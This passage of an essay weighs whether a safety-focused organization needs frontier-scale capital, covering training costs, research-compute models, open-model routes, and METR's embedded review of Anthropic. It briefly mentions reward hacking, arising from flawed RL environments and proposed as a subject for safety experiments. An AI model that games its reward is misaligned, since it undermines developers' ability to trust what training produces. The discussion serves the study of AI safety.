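| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o1 and o3, but they scored higher, mostly because OpenAI had trained them with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of environments for this kind of training. It has to build and test them, and a flaw in one can lead to reward hacking. So Anthropic uses compute to find out which environments work before it starts the final run, and the run's FLOP count doesn't include that compute.

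Leading labs also use more and more compute to run AI agents that write code, set up experiments and analyze the results. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimate that these agents have increased their productivity about 12-fold. An agent does the work of a researcher, but the lab spends money on chips instead of a salary. A small lab with excellent researchers used to have an advantage that a richer competitor couldn't easily buy. If agents keep improving, the competitor can buy more of that work by running more of them, and it can run them on internal models that nobody else has.

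### More ideas need more experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model, taken from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, to connect research work with research compute. The rate at which a lab improves its methods is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is the amount of research labor, whether people or AI agents do it, and C is the compute available for experiments. Researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work, and compute is no use without ideas to test.

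Here is what the formula implies for labs with different amounts of each:

| Research labor | Research compute | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 43 | 0.01 | 1 |

A nonprofit with as many good researchers and agents as a leading lab, but only 1% of the lab's compute for experiments, would find improvements at about an eighth of the lab's speed. To keep up, it would need 43 times as much research labor as the lab, which no nonprofit is likely to have.

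Tadepalli used the model to question an estimate by METR, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, that AI itself caused about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. His argument goes like this:

1. AI makes research labor K times as productive.
2. With more ideas to test, each extra unit of research compute becomes more valuable, so the lab has good reason to buy K times as much of it.
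3. Progress then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.
4. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55% of that increase and compute for 45%.

Applying this to the 80% attributes 44% to AI's direct effect and 36% to the extra compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is less than half and says the result does not depend on the exact formula.

This depends on Anthropic having bought that much more research compute. Chips are in short supply, so it may have got less, in which case AI accounts for more of the acceleration. Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending fits Tadepalli's account but isn't strong evidence for it. Spending was also growing before the acceleration, and Cotra notes that a lab needs steadily more labor and compute just to maintain its pace, since new multipliers get harder to find.

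The exponents are also uncertain. In this model, a lab that wants the fastest progress for its money would spend 55% of its research budget on labor and 45% on compute. In 2025, however, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else except serving customers, so compute made up at least 58% of its research budget. Experiments may matter more than the formula assumes, or the $4.1 billion may already include a good deal of labor in the form of AI agents.

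This spending was Anthropic's choice, and a more careful lab might have needed less. Anthropic's own results partly support this. Epoch AI found that Anthropic had significantly less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet by late 2026 its Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on Anthropic's index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. (Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so the small lead may not be real.) A lab evidently doesn't need the largest budget to be at the frontier. But Anthropic was still spending billions, so its results are no evidence that a lab could compete on a hundredth of that.

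### What if someone else has the recipe?

Among people worried about the spread of dangerous AI, backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic improvements public and rely on inspectors to monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model takes less than 10^26 FLOP, much smaller clusters become dangerous and a secret project is easier to hide.

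The same reasoning applies to a lab with good intentions and little money, provided it can get the recipe. The estimated $160 million is not far above the $137 million in cash that donors gave OpenAI as a nonprofit, and some of the Claude models took considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. The price should also fall quickly. The Rosetta Stone estimate implies an 8.4-fold drop each year, so a $160 million run would cost about $19 million after one year and $2.3 million after two.

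To finish 81 million GPU-hours in three months, a lab would still have to rent about 37,000 chips like DeepSeek's at once, which is difficult during a shortage. Buying the chips and their servers instead would cost about $1.2 billion at the price SemiAnalysis's estimate implies.

The recipe is harder to get. DeepSeek published its methods, but Anthropic keeps most of its own secret. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A lab would also need the training data and RL environments, or the money to make its own. If Anthropic is right that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, even well-funded labs can't yet build the same models for $160 million.

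Nesov was less alarmed than backslashN because the most capable models may still need large training runs. He guessed that the improvements Anthropic found in 2026 cut the required compute about threefold. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a lab with all those improvements would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2.

DeepSeek's position suggests that the training recipe matters more than the cost of the final run. At V3's rate, a pretraining run ten times as large as V4-Pro's would cost about $144 million more, less than 1% of the $23 billion DeepSeek raised in 2026. Export controls may well have kept it from getting enough chips in one place. But if DeepSeek had lacked only the money for a larger final run, it could have caught up for far less than it raised.

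## 2025 and 2026: low-capital routes open to a safety-focused organization

A safety-focused organization with a few tens of millions of dollars can't buy Anthropic's recipe or raise what DeepSeek raised in 2026. How much that matters depends on whether an organization needs its own frontier models to have much influence on the safety of AI, which is premise 1 of the capital-requirement argument. The best open-weight models trail the public frontier by about four months on average, so the premise holds only for work that can't wait four months or that needs more than a good model.

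### Four reasons to want a frontier model

People who defend premise 1 usually have at least one of four purposes in mind: studying how the newest models behave, setting industry norms by example, having a voice in policy, and keeping a careful company in the lead.

In the agenda of the Anthropic Institute, its group for studying AI's effects on the world, Anthropic (2026) repeats its 2023 claim that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems, and applies the same logic to research on security, the economy and society. For a large part of safety research, though, a model four months behind the frontier is close enough. The answers to questions such as whether a kind of training makes models deceptive, or how to detect deception from a model's internal workings, probably change little from one release to the next. Researchers can also look inside an open-weight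 model and train it further, which Anthropic said in 2023 they would not be able to do by paying for access to another company's model.

Researchers can't find out what the newest model can do by studying an older one. Owning a frontier model solves only part of that problem, because a lab can examine its own unreleased models but not its rivals'. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a model may already be helping Anthropic's staff build its successor while the public still sees the previous generation. Even a second safety-focused lab with billions of dollars and its own frontier models wouldn't see that model.

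Dario Amodei relies more on the second purpose, setting norms. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his October 2026 reply to nine criticisms of Anthropic by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's strategy has always been a "race to the top", in which it raises the bar for the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He said such practices are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". One of his examples was the strict safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons, which he said had cost Anthropic business.

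The mechanism is plausible. If a leading company keeps its customers despite a costly safeguard, its rivals can't easily claim that the same safeguard would ruin them. A lab needs more than a few customers to show this. One that is four months behind the leaders could perhaps attract enough, since DeepSeek and Moonshot compete with the leaders for some of the same customers.

Leaders can also set bad examples. Calvin's list includes the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. This version dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility, but any other company can now cite it when weakening its own rules. Some norms come from organizations with no frontier models. METR's measure of task length, for example,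 has become a common way to describe what AI can do, and Mozilla and Fogelson et al. both used it to compare developers.

On policy, Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans, when supporting regulation was politically risky. But Encode, which has no models, co-sponsored the law. Legislators may also discount a company's views on its own regulation. Calvin criticized a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress because it would have overridden significant parts of state law. A model a few months behind the frontier probably adds little influence on policy, because an advocacy group doesn't need one and legislators give a company special attention mainly if it is one of the few that the law is about.

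A follower gives up whatever safety benefit comes with a lead. The usual hope is that a careful company in the lead could slow down when its models became dangerous. According to Tom's Hardware, however, Anthropic has said it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would merely change who leads. Amodei did announce a delay of at least six weeks before pretraining Anthropic's next frontier model, so a lead may give a company some time, but probably not much. On Anthropic's own capability index, OpenAI's best public model was three points behind Claude Fable 5.2, less than the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

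### Open models from a nonprofit and a public body

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, released Olmo 3 in November 2025. Ai2 published the model's parameters, training data, code and copies saved at many points during training. It estimated that its largest reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters, took 56 days to train on 1,024 H100s, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That is less than half the cost of DeepSeek's final runs for V3 and R1. The model scored about 77% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, close to the 79.8% R1 had scored ten months earlier. Like DeepSeek's figure, Ai2's estimate leaves out most experiments and all salaries.

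Ai2 can afford several such runs. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year, to an Ai2 project to build open models for science. Premise 3 of the capital-requirement argument omits governments, but the US government supplied about half of this money. Nvidia, which benefits when more people train models, supplied the rest.

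Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the country's national supercomputing center released Apertus in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. It took about 6 million GPU-hours on a public supercomputer. At $2 an hour that would be $12 million, though the chips were newer than DeepSeek's and would probably cost more to rent. By the rule of thumb, pretraining took

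6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is nearly twice as much as DeepSeek used for V3, for a weaker model. Apertus is a dense model, and its developers did not give it reasoning training like R1's. They also left out text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even text that predated the opt-out. Apertus is in effect an attempt to set a norm with a model well behind the frontier. It shows that a developer can train a large model while respecting opt-outs, but a leading lab could reply that it needs the data.

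For some safety research, these models are better than much stronger ones. A researcher who finds an odd behavior in Olmo can search the training data for its source and check when in training it appeared. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their parameters but not their training data, so nobody outside those companies can do the same with V4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. These models are less capable, though, and researchers can't study how a model behaves during a day-long programming task if it can't carry one out.

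### Further training of somebody else's model

An organization can skip pretraining by starting from an open base model. Prime Intellect, a San Francisco startup, released INTELLECT-3 in November 2025, building it from the open base model of GLM-4.5-Air, which Zhipu had already paid to pretrain. The model has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion per token. Prime Intellect trained it on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning (RL), using 512 Nvidia H200 chips for about two months. That is roughly 740,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.5 million at $2 an hour or $2.2 million at $3.

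Zhipu had also given the base model further training of its own, so the two finished models make a useful comparison. These are Prime Intellect's scores:

| Test | GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu) | INTELLECT-3 (Prime Intellect) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 84.6% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 61.5% | 69.3% |
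| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3% | 74.4% |

A company that had raised roughly $20 million by early 2025 improved on the original developer's version by six to eight points in mathematics and programming, and by about one point in science. R1 also gained more in mathematics and programming than in science, because reinforcement learning adds skill more readily than knowledge.

Prime Intellect used this method to build a better model, but a safety group could use it to study RL itself. For instance, it could train one base model with several reward schemes and see which lead to reward hacking. A few million dollars would pay for an experiment of that size, and the group would control every step, which it could not do as a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic.

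The group would still depend on whoever trained the base model. It would inherit flaws that it might not find, since it couldn't inspect the original training data. It would also need new base models as old ones fell behind, and it could get them only while companies such as Zhipu kept giving them away.

### A patron, or investors willing to wait

A single patron can fund a lab near the frontier, as the hedge fund High-Flyer did with DeepSeek until 2026. On roughly $500 million a year, by Interconnects' estimate, DeepSeek briefly matched the public frontier in reasoning and then stayed within several months of it. No customer or outside shareholder could tell it what to build. But a lab with a single patron depends on that person's wealth and continued interest. DeepSeek was lucky that its patron, Liang Wenfeng, also ran the lab. A safety organization would more likely have to persuade a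 donor every year that its models were the best use of half a billion dollars.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has investors but deliberately has no products. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started the company with two others in June 2024 and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. By November 2025 it had not released a model.

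SSI therefore shows that a lab can raise outside capital without earning commercial revenue, although premise 4 treats the two as one. Sutskever found investors willing to fund years of research with no product to sell. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that SSI was less outspent than it looked, because its rivals use much of their computing to serve customers. But even counting only research compute, Anthropic spent over $4.4 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly 50% more than SSI had raised by 2025.

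He also told Patel that SSI's plan could change, since superintelligence might take a long time and the world might benefit from seeing powerful AI before then. OpenAI also hoped to put off the question of revenue when it started its for-profit company in 2019, but it had to build a product within about a year. SSI has already gone longer than that without one, but few founders could raise $3 billion on their reputation. As long as SSI releases nothing, it also sets no public example for other companies to follow.

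### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR, a nonprofit evaluator that trains no frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and involved about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. If a full-time employee costs $500,000 a year including overheads, the staff time cost about $265,000, slightly less than DeepSeek's reported cost for R1's training stage.

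For that money, METR learned things it could not have learned by training a model. Anthropic showed it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and forecasts, and let it question the researchers who understood them. METR called the access "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them.

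Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses, and 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

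The access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what the company believed. In August, according to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just under two, and METR calculated from its figures that one indicator implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

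In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

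AP (2026) reported the twofold estimate the same day, and Mowshowitz writes that the assessment led many people to expect faster progress. Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher whose model of research progress Tadepalli used, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A small nonprofit without a frontier model thus changed the debate about how fast AI is improving.

### What METR couldn't publish

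The assessment's main limit is that outsiders can't check most of it. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR "much more than would be ideal", as METR says in a passage Brinsa quotes.

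The redactions matter most for forecasts. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so the claim that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration is among the hardest to check. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up.

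Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that it is not, after Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that METR's employees are too close to the company. METR itself says that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those staff. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

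METR has shown in its published criticisms that it is willing to contradict Anthropic, which weakens the complaint that the two are too close. But it still lacks authority. In both reviews METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

Anthropic has since widened the arrangement. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment, though it kept the right to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to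 bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

This route depends on the consent of the companies under study. METR has also run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a company doesn't have to share Anthropic's aims to let evaluators in. But the deepest access so far came from a lab that says its purpose is safety. Defenders of premise 1 can fairly argue that the nonprofit route works better when at least one frontier lab wants outside scrutiny. A law could require companies to give access even if they don't want to. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz thinks legislators should see the unredacted report.

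### What safety research costs at a leading lab

If premise 1 is true because safety research needs frontier models, it helps to know how much of a frontier lab's budget goes to that research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes the figure as a snapshot of how the company allocated its resources.

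Anthropic gave no dollar amount, but its accounts allow a rough conversion. In the first half of 2026, research compute cost the company a little over $4.4 billion. At that rate, safety work would cost

0.06 × $4.4 billion ≈ $264 million per half-year

or about $530 million a year. But the week in question fell in the third quarter, when Anthropic's total computing bill rose to nearly $10 billion. If half of that also went to research, the company was spending about $20 billion a year on research compute, and 6% of that is $1.2 billion.

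The share is uncertain too. One week may not be typical, and it isn't obvious which work to count. Training a model to follow its instructions more faithfully makes it safer and also easier to sell. Dean and Larsen devote a whole supplement of their proposal on compute reporting to the line between capabilities research and other research. The table shows the yearly cost if the true share was half or twice what Anthropic estimated:

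| Share of research compute spent on safety | At the first-half rate | At the assumed third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.26 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 6% (Anthropic's estimate) | $0.53 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 12% | $1.1 billion | $2.4 billion |

All these figures exclude the salaries of safety researchers. They also rest on the assumption that "AI research and development compute" means the same thing in Anthropic's September estimate as in its accounts.

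Even the lowest figure is far more than METR, Ai2 or almost any charity spends on computing, which supports Anthropic's claim that safety research on frontier models is expensive. But the same research might cost an outside group less. Anthropic experiments on some of the largest models and has enough chips that its researchers don't need to be frugal. A group using smaller open-weight models could run many more experiments for the same money.

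That week, Anthropic spent about $16 of research compute on other work for every dollar it spent on safety. If the main reason to be at the frontier were access to models for safety research, this would be a very expensive way to get that access. A donor with $500 million a year could match the safety spending at the first-half rate without paying for the other 94%, but couldn't buy the chance to work on unreleased models. Amodei would add that the other 94% also pays for influence on norms and policy, and that customers cover much of the cost.

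The share of compute that goes to safety work is partly a matter of policy. Anthropic mentions reserving compute for safety work as one way to manage the pace of AI development. But labs could slow down without reserving compute for safety. In Dean and Larsen's invented example of a lab under a pacing agreement, capabilities research takes 20% of the compute and serving customers takes 51%, leaving 29% for safety and everything else.

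### Diffusion and independence

The case against a low-capital lab is that it might do harm without gaining much influence. A lab that trails the frontier does little to change the leaders' behavior, but if it releases its weights, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and keep a copy forever. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the largest developers' models and then to spread as costs fall. The months in between are the time available to prepare, and a charity that shortened that gap and released its weights would leave everyone less of it.

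This is a strong objection to publishing models close to the frontier but a weak one to Olmo or Apertus, because criminals can already get a far more capable open-weight model from Moonshot. A lab could also keep its weights private and use them only for research. McCandlish's defense of the redactions extends the worry to reports on how a lab works, which could also help its competitors. But the redactions also serve Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping its methods secret, so the two motives are difficult to separate.

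Evaluation work like METR's makes use of the months before a capability spreads, without shortening them. If evaluators find a dangerous ability in a leading lab's unreleased model, they can warn governments before the public gets the model. Open-weight models catch up about four months after release, on average. A lab behind the frontier that studied its own models would usually find the same ability only near the end of that period.

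Critics of the capital-heavy route say a lab that takes it loses its independence. Four of Calvin's nine criticisms are about Anthropic's ordinary pursuit of growth, including computing deals he puts at $500 billion. That is about 15 years of revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026, when Anthropic took in $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Payments will be spread over years and revenue is growing very fast, so the deals needn't end badly, but Anthropic's plans work only if it keeps growing. A company in that position would find a long pause much harder than a nonprofit with no such commitments.

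Calvin also cited Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which is a blunt statement of premise 1. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this and two other items on the list better. He called the computing deals ordinary business that predated his call for the industry to slow down. In his view, the sacrifices Anthropic made in the same year far outweigh Calvin's list. Those sacrifices include delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting export controls.

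Those decisions are evidence that outside investors have not taken over Anthropic's judgment. They are weaker evidence of how it would choose between safety and survival, because none of them threatened its survival. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, thinks Anthropic can be the best available option and still not be good enough. Much of the disagreement is about how hard AI safety is. Another well-funded Anthropic would help a great deal if safety mostly requires competent companies that care about it. But if it requires somebody who can tell a leading lab to stop, and be believed, an organization with less money and fewer obligations may be better placed to do that.
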